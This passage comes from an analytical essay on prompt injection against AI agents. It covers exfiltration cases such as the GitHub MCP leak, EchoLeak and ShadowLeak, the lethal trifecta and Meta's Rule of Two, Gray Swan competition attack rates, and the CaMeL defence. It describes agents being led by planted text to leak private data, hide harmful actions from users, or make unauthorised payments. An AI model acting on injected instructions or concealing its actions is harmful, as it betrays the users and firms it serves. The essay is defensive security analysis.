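| Broad interface | Shell working on the firm's own code | Browser on the open web |

Stein's label for generality determines a tool's row in this table but not its column, which can change without any change to the tool. GitHub's server belongs in the left column if a firm uses it only for a private repository that its own staff write in, and in the right column once the firm connects it to a public project.

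Defined APIs make it easier to control which operations an agent can carry out, but a stranger's text can still influence which of those operations the agent chooses, and private text can still end up in the arguments.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put instructions in the content that get the agent to collect the private data and send it to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three.

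| | Untrusted content | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's server | Issues in a public repository | Private repositories | Pull request in the public repository |
| Copilot before the fix | Emails from outside | The employee's mail, files and chats | Image loaded from an outside address |
| Browser with the user's logins | Almost any web page | Every account that is logged in | Any form, message or web address |

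Willison describes the GitHub case as a single tool mixing all three, though strictly it was one server with many tools. But an email tool that reads and sends messages does combine all three by itself. It exposes the agent to strangers' text, gives it access to the user's private correspondence, and lets it send that correspondence anywhere.

Of the three, a way to send data out is probably the easiest to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even just to load an image, and any link that the user might click. EchoLeak fits this description, and Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. His list of earlier cases begins with ChatGPT in April 2023 and includes Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless present EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production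 system. Ravia makes the more defensible claim that it was the first such attack on a major AI product to need no specific action from the user.

Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the cases on Willison's list, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. This works when one company controls the whole product, but it doesn't help people who assemble their own agent from several vendors' tools, because no vendor knows what the others' tools can do.

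Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to filter out, say, 95% of attacks, because that rate would be unacceptable in web security. An attacker who fails can rephrase the text and try again. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) discusses research in which attackers who could adapt to each defence broke 12 published defences, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. Avoiding the trifecta doesn't require recognising an attack, which is its main advantage over a filter.

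### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft. If a deceived agent deletes a file or pays the wrong supplier, the attacker doesn't need any data to come out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, extends the idea to such actions. It says that, until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

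- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't operate autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to validate them. An agent's properties can also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet, then loses the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

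The agent in the GitHub case had all three properties, so the rule would have required supervising it or removing one of them. Hiding outsiders' issues would have kept the attacker's instructions away from the agent. Denying it access to the private repositories would have left it with nothing secret to publish, and limiting it to reading would have prevented the pull request. Claude Desktop's default confirmations technically satisfied the rule, at least until the user chose "Always Allow". Meta acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

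Willison welcomed the rule because it covers changes of state, but he objected to part of Meta's diagram. The diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as safe if the agent has no access to anything sensitive. Willison argues that this combination can still do harm. Microsoft (2026) gives an example in which a stranger's issue led an agent to propose adding malicious code to a project's documentation. The agent had tools for searching the repository, reading its files and proposing changes, and the attack didn't depend on any secret.

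This agent had all three properties if a repository many people rely on counts as a sensitive system, as Meta could argue. But if "sensitive" covers anything an attacker might want to damage, then under the rule an agent that reads strangers' text can change almost nothing without supervision. Meta states that the rule supplements least privilege and other security principles rather than replacing them.

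### Writing the missing rule

Agents with narrow tools can leak private data too, but a tool's generality still matters because it affects how easily an operator can fix the problem. When Microsoft advises developers to apply the Rule of Two, it groups GitHub's MCP server with a shell and a web-fetching tool, because all three can change state or communicate. But an operator can fix the GitHub server much more easily than the other two.

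Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. The operator's software blocks any call that names a different repository from the one in earlier calls. An agent that has read an issue in the public Pac-Man project then can't open a private repository until the user starts a new session. Like the payment limit, this rule takes a few lines of code and doesn't require anyone to judge whether the issue's text is malicious. However, it also blocks legitimate work across two repositories. And because it relies on each call naming its repository, a search across the whole account would need a separate rule.

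Access tokens can enforce a similar limit outside the agent. GitHub gives the MCP server used by its cloud agent a token that, by default, can only read the current repository. Even if an attacker fully controls the agent's requests to the server, GitHub will refuse any request to access another repository or change the current one.

GitHub has since added other controls to the server, so its makers could do more than the original report implied, although users still have to choose the right settings. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began checking calls that involve public repositories for exposed secrets, such as credentials, and blocking them by default. This would help with a leaked password but probably not with a salary or a plan to move abroad, because those have no recognisable format. In December, GitHub (2025) announced that users could enable individual tools. Until then, someone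 who wanted only two common tools, for reading files and pull requests, had to load two groups containing 27 tools in total. The server also began removing hidden text from issues, but this doesn't remove visible instructions.

The same update introduced lockdown mode, which hides contributions to public repositories made by anyone without permission to change the code. This removes most untrusted content, but some agents are built to read that content. GitHub says developers may need to turn lockdown off for tasks such as sorting new issues and detecting spam. *GitInject* (2026) also notes that agents in GitHub workflows must read strangers' issues and proposed changes to do their work. For an agent that sorts public bug reports, withdrawing access to private repositories would interfere much less with its work than hiding those reports, because the task doesn't need private repositories.

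Enforced rules can also have bugs. A 2026 entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* describes a flaw in lockdown mode: on servers with several users, the software ran everyone's checks with the first user's credentials. A programmer can at least find and correct such a mistake, because it is in ordinary code.

A rule also protects only the people who apply it. In July 2026, more than a year after the first demonstration, the security company Noma reported a similar leak in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets agents handle repository tasks automatically. SiliconANGLE's *'GitLost' vulnerability let GitHub's AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) says the workflow Noma tested could read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones, and comment publicly. A stranger's issue led the agent to post a file from a private repository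 as a public comment, with no human approval. GitHub had safeguards against this, but Noma found a way around them. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) observes that such systems rely partly on the model's behaviour to enforce their boundaries. Limiting the workflow to its own repository would have prevented this leak even if the model had followed all the instructions in the issue.

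EchoLeak is less encouraging because Copilot's customers couldn't write the missing rule themselves. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, so companies depended on Microsoft, which took about four months to fix it. But Microsoft could apply the fix on its own servers for every customer at once. Copilot also remained useful, because answering questions about documents rarely requires loading images from strangers' websites.

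### Why a browser is harder to fix

A browser logged in to the user's accounts usually has all three parts of the trifecta from the start, and they are difficult to separate. Even a read-only browser can send out private data, because opening a page sends its address to the website, and an agent can put the data in that address. With GitHub's server, a request to read an issue goes to GitHub and not to an outsider, but a browser's request can go straight to the attacker.

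A shell with internet access has the same problem, since it can fetch pages and read the user's files. Willison describes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor in which a web page led Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. Antigravity then sent them out by opening a malicious site in a browser.

Meta suggests ways to make browsing agents comply with its rule, each of which limits what the agent can do. A research assistant can fill in forms and visit any address if it runs in a sandbox without the user's logins and has little private information beyond the user's request. Like logging the agent out, this prevents it from paying an invoice through the bank's website. Meta's travel assistant has access to the user's private information, but it needs confirmation for any booking and can open only addresses that trusted sources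 have returned, not ones it has written itself. This prevents leaks through web addresses fairly well, but also rules out much of the open web.

Removing the untrusted content would mean restricting the browser to sites where strangers can't write, which excludes most email, shops and social networks. A shell without an internet connection can still edit code, but it can't download the software that many projects need. An operator can make any of these changes, and for some tasks the loss is small. However, GitHub's permissions can be limited to match the task, such as to one repository or to read access, whereas a browser uses logins and internet access for almost everything it does.

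### Several narrow tools together

The advantage of narrow tools shrinks as an agent gains more of them. Willison objects to MCP partly because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a large study of MCP servers, looks for tools that bring in outside text, tools that reach private data, and tools that send text out. It describes how an attacker can chain these tools to do what none of them could do alone.

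A vulnerability called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which searches the web and writes reports. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that a malicious email could lead the agent to find sensitive information in a connected Gmail inbox and send it out by visiting a web address. The Gmail connection gave the agent both the untrusted text and the private data, and the browsing tool let it send the data out. The web request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have detected it. OpenAI had fixed the problem by early August 2025, and there was no evidence of real victims.

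That example included a general tool, but an agent can move data between services without one. Suppose an agent has narrow tools for ten services and can read and write in each. Data from any service could then end up in any of the other nine, which gives 90 possible routes. Not all of them would be dangerous, but someone who reviewed the ten tools separately would have considered none of them. With tools for enough services, the agent can reach most of the accounts that a logged-in browser could.

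An agent with several narrow tools would still be easier to constrain than one with a browser, because each tool call specifies a service and an operation. The operator could forbid the agent from posting to a public service after it reads an outside email, or use software that tracks where each piece of data came from. But the number of possible tool combinations grows faster than the number of tools, and people may add tools without revisiting the earlier rules. Approval may not catch the problem either. GitHub warns that once someone has configured an MCP server for its Copilot agent, the agent can use the server's tools without asking for approval.

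The firm with the 90-pound invoice could run into this gradually. Its agent might start with a tool that reads suppliers' emails, another that looks up the firm's accounts, and the payment tool. A malicious email could affect which approved supplier the agent pays, within the limit, but the agent would have no obvious way to send the accounts to anyone. Later, the firm might add a tool that posts delivery updates on a public page of its website. That tool does one harmless thing, and the firm could approve it after a careful review, but an email from a supplier could now lead the agent to publish the firm's accounts.

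## Attack rates for tool-calling, coding and computer-use agents

The risk that a supplier's email leads an agent to publish the firm's accounts depends on how often the agent follows instructions in emails. If it does follow them, the amount of harm depends on its tools. People who call browser agents dangerous often mean both that attackers hijack them more often and that a hijacked browser can do more damage. The attacks on browsers and on GitHub's server mainly support the claim about damage, because the researchers published their successes without counting their failures.

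The best evidence on how often attackers succeed comes from a public competition. Attackers succeeded more often against agents with narrow tools than against agents that could use a shell or a mouse, although the reverse was true for some models. These results don't support the claim that broader tools make hijacking easier.

### How the competition worked

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results of a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. Its co-authors include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models; 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but participants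 didn't know which model they were attacking.

Each scenario began with a harmless request, such as checking an inbox for urgent messages. The participant controlled one piece of material the agent would read, such as the body of a marketing email, and tried to make the agent take one specified harmful action. In the inbox scenario, the action was to mark an email about an important contract deadline as read. The agent had a single turn to respond but could call several tools during it.

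In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent both did the harm and hid it from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final message concealed it. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the action check, and two used only the message check. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to read only the final message. For example, a user who learns from that message that the agent marked an email as read can still open the email.

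The published rates are therefore lower than the rates at which agents took the harmful action. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, succeeded in 8.5% of attempts. It apparently took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but the same breakdown implies that it took the harmful action in about 2%. The higher figures matter more for irreversible actions, such as paying a criminal, because the money is lost even if the agent reports the payment honestly.

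In other ways the competition made attacks easier than usual. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text, knew which action they had to trigger, and could revise a failed attempt. Gray Swan also asked developers to turn off any filters that would have screened the text. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

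### Rates in the three settings

The competition covered three kinds of agent.

| Setting | What the agent used | Scenarios | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Tools for particular domains, such as shopping, finance and healthcare | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | Commands and file edits in a code repository | 15 | 2.51% |

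Tool-use agents had the narrowest tools but the highest attack success rate. Attackers succeeded roughly half as often against coding agents, which could run commands, about as broad a tool as an agent can have. This is the opposite of what we would expect if broad tools made an agent easier to hijack.

Some models differ from the averages. Dziemian and colleagues write that tool use was the most vulnerable setting for every model except Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, which had an attack rate of 1.1% in computer use and 0.6% in tool use. But their figures show that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant model, was also easier to hijack in computer use (16.2%) than in tool use (8.9%).

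Attack success rates depended much more on the model than on the setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall rate was 17 times that of Opus 4.5, while the rate for tool use was about twice the rate for coding. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini as against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

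### Why the settings are hard to compare

The competition measured how often agents follow an attacker's instructions once they have read them, but not how often agents encounter such instructions, which depends heavily on their tools. A browser agent may read dozens of strangers' pages in an afternoon, whereas a payment tool returns none. An agent with narrow tools could therefore follow a larger share of the malicious instructions it reads and still be hijacked less often.

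The three settings also used different tasks and different harmful actions. The 95% confidence interval for tool use is narrow (4.68% to 4.96%) because participants made so many attempts, but it doesn't account for the choice of scenarios. There were only eight computer-use scenarios, so replacing two with easier ones could change their average substantially. A fairer test would give the same malicious invoice to two agents, one with a pay(payee, amount) tool and one using the bank's website, and count how often each paid the wrong supplier.

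The environments varied in realism. Gray Swan built the coding scenarios from real repositories and records of real coding sessions, but used simple mock websites for computer use. For tool use, a language model simulated some of the tools' results, and others were written in advance. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like developers' safety training material. If so, the low attack rate for coding reflects the models' training, and attacks might succeed more often against an agent using a shell in an unfamiliar setting.

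Screenshots could raise or lower the rate. A model that reads images poorly may miss the attacker's text, or may try to obey it and click the wrong button, and both would count as failed attacks. But a model trained to resist malicious instructions in text may resist them less well when they appear in an image. The competition doesn't separate these effects.

Three of the 13 models couldn't process images, so only the tool-use and coding averages include them. At least one of them, Kimi K2, was more vulnerable than average, so leaving it out may have made computer use look safer by comparison. This can't explain the whole difference, because most of the models tested in all three settings also had their highest attack rate in tool use.

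Participants could also choose what to attack, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. If the best attackers preferred the tool-use scenarios, that alone would raise the attack rate there. Uneven effort is a smaller problem for comparing models than for comparing settings, because most models were attacked by between 130 and 160 people.

### Newer models

Most models in the competition date from 2025. Developers have since published lower attack rates for newer models, usually from their own tests. These tests suggest that Anthropic's models were, for some time, most vulnerable during computer use.

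Anthropic's attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, differ sharply by setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks in a coding environment never succeeded, even with 200 attempts. In a graphical computer-use environment, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model could reason at length before acting. Both settings involve broad tools, so breadth alone can't explain the difference.

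Two months later, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the company's report, compares it with two earlier models.

| Model | Computer use, one attempt | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.7% | 0% |

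The attack rate for computer use fell about 40-fold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, although a mouse and keyboard remained just as general. The high rate for Opus 4.6 therefore came from a weakness in that model and was not an unavoidable result of giving it a general-purpose tool.

The browser figures all correspond to whole numbers out of 148, so they probably give the share of test cases in which an attacker succeeded, rather than the share of individual attempts. Anthropic had earlier published a browser rate for Opus 4.5 of 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones. That rate was the share of individual attacks that succeeded, using an automated attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Opus 4.6's 80.4% therefore doesn't mean that it was ten times easier to hijack than Opus 4.5.

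Attack rates have stayed low for later Claude models. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on the model's browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. Those scenarios aren't a random sample of real situations, and even if they were, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

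Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Computer use may still be the hardest setting for smaller models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from October, largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But Haiku did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan test, where most of its remaining vulnerability was in graphical computer use.

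OpenAI's published rates combine tool-calling, coding and computer use, so we can't tell from them whether its models have the same weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its 2026 competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This 8.5% can't be compared with Gemini's, which was a rate for single attempts.

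OpenAI's internal results look much better, with the average success rate of indirect attacks falling from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. However, OpenAI generates these tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so the results partly reflect training against the same attacker. Gray Swan's test is more independent, but not completely, because Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that worked on their own models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages aren't the probability of a breach in real use.

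The gap between Astra's 8.5% and the 2.0% that The Decoder gives for Opus 5 is weak evidence about which model is safer. Both figures come from Gray Swan and allow 15 attempts, but the companies may have used different sets of attacks and different safeguards.

### What happens over 200 attempts

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. Attempts against Opus 4.5 in the competition succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, if attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 - 0.995^200, or about 63%.

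At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, an attacker would need eight attempts for a better than even chance of success. To keep the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts below 1%, a developer would have to reduce the rate per attempt to about 1 in 20,000, a hundredth of Opus 4.5's rate.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the chance usually rises more slowly than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for repeated attempts with very strong attacks.

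| Attempts | Predicted from the single-attempt rate | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The gap was larger for Opus 4.6 in computer use, where a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in eight attempts would have succeeded about 79% of the time. In Anthropic's test, attackers needed 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. With safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

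The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average is still 0.5%. But 200 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario now have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, because attacks never work in nine of the ten scenarios.

The competition's results fit this explanation. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 over 37 scenarios (the analysis leaves out four from a pilot round), or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of the scenarios should have seen at least one success. Only 13 of the 37 (35%) did, though this may also be partly because participants neglected some scenarios. Most operators would then face a lower risk than the average suggests, but an operator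 whose agent works in one of the weak situations faces a far higher risk and can't tell that from a published rate.

Other things make 200 real attempts less effective than the formula implies. Resending text that has already failed adds little to the chance of success. Attackers outside a competition rarely see the agent's conversation, and an operator who notices the first 20 malicious emails can block the sender.

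However, attackers learn from their failures and reuse what works. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. One participant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker with a working attack therefore has a much better chance than 1 in 200.

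Reuse matters most when many firms run the same model. Suppose one malicious text in 100 can hijack the model, and that text succeeds in half of attempts, so the average success rate is again 0.5%. An attacker who sends a single text to 200 firms then has a 99% chance of hijacking no agents and a 1% chance of hijacking about 100 at once. That is a much lower chance of hitting at least one firm than the 63% if attempts were independent, but simultaneous hijackings are worse for a bank or an insurer that serves many of the firms.

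### From a hijack to a loss

An attack success rate counts every success equally. In one of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded if the agent posted a one-star review when the user had asked for five stars. In others, it succeeded if the agent opened a garage door or added a backdoor to a program. Attackers succeeded more often in tool use than in coding, but that doesn't show they could have done more harm in tool use.

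The difference can outweigh any plausible gap between the rates. Suppose the firm has 50,000 pounds in its account, and a malicious invoice succeeds as often as the competition's average attack. If the agent uses the payment tool, the attack succeeds 4.82% of the time but can move at most 100 pounds, so the average loss per attempt is under five pounds. If the agent uses a mouse and keyboard on the bank's website, the attack succeeds only 3.13% of the time but might empty the account, so the average loss could reach 1,565 pounds. A developer would have to reduce the rate for computer use to about 1 in 10,000 to make the two losses equal.

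These sums hold only if the competition's rates apply to real invoices and the bank sets no limit of its own. But a firm can use the payment tool's limit without knowing the success rate. With a daily limit of 100 pounds and a list of approved payees, 200 attempts in a day can cost the firm no more than 100 pounds, even if every one succeeds.

A narrow tool can still cause a large loss. For example, one that transfers cryptocurrency without a limit can empty a wallet in a single call.

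Broad tools may also make a hijack more likely in a way the competition couldn't measure, because each scenario specified one harmful action and the attack failed if the agent refused it. Anthropic notes that a real attacker can exploit any of the actions open to a browser agent. If the agent refuses to send money, the attacker may settle for the emails it can access.

Agents with broad tools can also cause losses when nobody has hijacked them, for example by making a payment because they misunderstood the user. Training a model to ignore strangers' instructions does not prevent such mistakes. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications, using tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0%, and GPT-6 Astra at 6.8%. When the models received written instructions on when to ask the user for approval,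 the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, so mistakes should be rarer in ordinary use.

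## A security design that works best with narrow tools

Better training lowers the share of attacks that succeed, but it can't guarantee that the next one will fail. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, is built on the assumption that a model may follow instructions in any text it reads, and it limits what can happen when the model does. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it as the first prompt injection defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

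CaMeL has blocked nearly every attack in published tests with narrow tools, though the agent also completes fewer tasks. When the agent uses a mouse and keyboard instead, it loses more of its usefulness and CaMeL's security guarantee covers less.

### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, which divides an agent's work between two language models. The planner receives the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never reads an email, a file or a web page. The reader handles that material but has no tools. If the planner needs an address from an email, it asks the reader to find it and then refers to the answer by a name such as "address", without seeing what it contains. (Willison calls the two the privileged and quarantined models, and the arrangement the dual LLM pattern.)

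CaMeL's planner writes all the steps in advance, as a program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and calls the tools. It labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it, and a value derived from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function. Depending on the labels, the interpreter makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

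Security researchers call this kind of tracking information-flow control. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), it governs where data can go after a program gains access to it. Ordinary permissions, such as an access token for one repository, only determine whether the program can get the data.

Dividing the work also helps with privacy. A firm could use a powerful cloud model as the planner and run a smaller reader on its own computers, so the planner's provider would never receive the firm's documents.

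### Sending a report to the address in Bob's note

Suppose an employee asks the agent to "send the report to the address in Bob's note". The planner receives only those words and writes a four-step program.

| Step | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|
| Open Bob's note | Labels the text as coming from the note |
| Ask the reader for the email address in the note | Labels the address as derived from the note |
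| Open the report | Labels the report as readable only by staff |
| Email the report to the address | Checks whether this address may receive the report |

An attacker might add text to the note telling the agent to send the customer list to a stranger. This text may mislead the model that reads the note, but that model can only return an answer, and no step in the program opens the customer list. The program can also require the answer to have the form of an email address, so the model can't pass on the attacker's instruction as text.

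A cleverer attacker would replace Bob's address with their own. With only the two models, the program would still take the right steps in the right order, but the agent would send the report to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this weakness in Willison's original idea and added the labels to address it. The labels record that the address came from the note and that only staff may read the report, so an outside address fails the interpreter's check.

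The interpreter can then ask the employee whether to send the report to that address. But if Bob works outside the firm, his real address fails the same check, and the employee can answer correctly only if they already know his address.

Labels don't show whether data are true. If the attacker replaces Bob's address with another employee's, the report goes to the wrong person and passes every check. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of an assistant that sends today's schedule to the user's boss. Malicious text in the calendar can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the schedule the boss receives.

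The firm with the 90-pound invoice would have the same problem. A forged invoice could only make its agent pay an invoice, but the forger would choose the payee and the amount. A strict policy would refuse any payee that came from an email, which would also stop the firm from paying genuine invoices automatically. A looser policy would allow payments of up to 100 pounds to approved suppliers, but the firm's payment tool already had that rule, so the same losses would be possible.

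### The cost in unfinished tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel applications. Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL "effectively solves" it. Later tests by others confirmed that attacks almost never succeed, but the agent left many ordinary tasks unfinished.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, first without the policies and then with them.

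| Model and setting | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

With the policies off, CaMeL still has two models and a program fixed in advance, and these stopped almost every attack. Turning the policies on stopped the last few but nearly halved the number of tasks completed. The size of this drop is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with policies on runs from about 11% to 64%. The attack totals differ because some runs didn't finish.

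Fixing the program in advance works so well here because most of the attacks needed a tool that the program never called. Garby and colleagues put 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in this category. For example, a program that summarises recent transactions has no step that sends money.

Two attacks in that category nevertheless succeeded with the policies off, both on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner had no access to the instructions in advance, so it wrote a program that could call any tool they specified. This satisfied the user's request but let whoever wrote the file control which tools the agent used.

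The policies are more useful than the table suggests. AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to make an agent do something extra, which a fixed program prevents on its own. An attacker who knew that the agent used CaMeL would change the data instead, as with Bob's address, and only the policies could stop that.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that on the full AgentDojo benchmark, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own rival system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. Garby and colleagues also have a rival system, and neither team had much reason to tune CaMeL for its best performance.

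However, CaMeL also substantially reduced agents' success in a study co-written by one of its designers. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL with its policies off on a set of multistep professional tasks. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planners apparently anticipate more of what a program will need, so the drop may keep shrinking.

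The measured benefit is also smaller for newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and made 949 attacks on each model. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of them succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. On this test, CaMeL prevented no attacks on GPT-5.5, and the model completed fewer ordinary tasks with it. But they warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model tested on a large scale. A better attack can raise a low success rate, but no wording can add a step to a program that CaMeL's planner has already written.

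### Exceptions to the policies

CaMeL's policies block so many tasks because people often want an agent to take sensitive actions based on outside information. Garby and colleagues give the example of finding a friend's payment details on the friend's website and sending them $50. A policy that forbids payments based on web pages blocks this task.

Their own agent, Randori, allows exceptions. Its planner can mark specific outside data as acceptable for a specific step, and does so before any outside content could influence it. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Only two of 1,296 attacks across three models succeeded. Randori has some advantage in this comparison because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies.

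In both successful attacks, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with their own payment request. When Randori allows no exceptions, it blocks this attack but also refuses the genuine request. Debenedetti and colleagues found the same case and excluded it from the threats that CaMeL is meant to stop. Because the user has told the agent to trust the file, recording that the payment details came from it doesn't help. A person or another model would have to flag the request as suspicious.

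Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the risk that users who are asked too many questions will approve everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still finds such policies hard to think through and is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to do it.

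### How labels get lost

CaMeL can only enforce a policy if its labels are right, and Garby and colleagues found mistakes in how the interpreter assigns them. Suppose a program sets a value to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program doesn't change the value, so the interpreter leaves it marked as public. But anyone who sees the "yes" can infer that the balance is high.

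An outsider can't write the planner's program, so this flaw matters only if the planner itself writes that kind of code. Another flaw is more worrying. When a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, which programs do all the time, the interpreter starts treating that value as trusted. Programmers can fix both flaws. Garby and colleagues used proof-checking software to prove that the tracking in Randori's underlying interpreter is correct, which nobody has done for CaMeL.

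Labels are harder to keep when a language model processes the text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) observes that models paraphrase and combine what they read, so a label attached to one sentence may not survive in a summary. CaMeL therefore gives the reader's answer the labels of everything that went into it. This is safe but imprecise. If the reader summarises nine emails from colleagues and one from a stranger, the whole summary is treated as if it came from the stranger, and a strict policy may refuse to use any of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much each source contributed to an output, but a policy based on estimates could not offer a firm guarantee.

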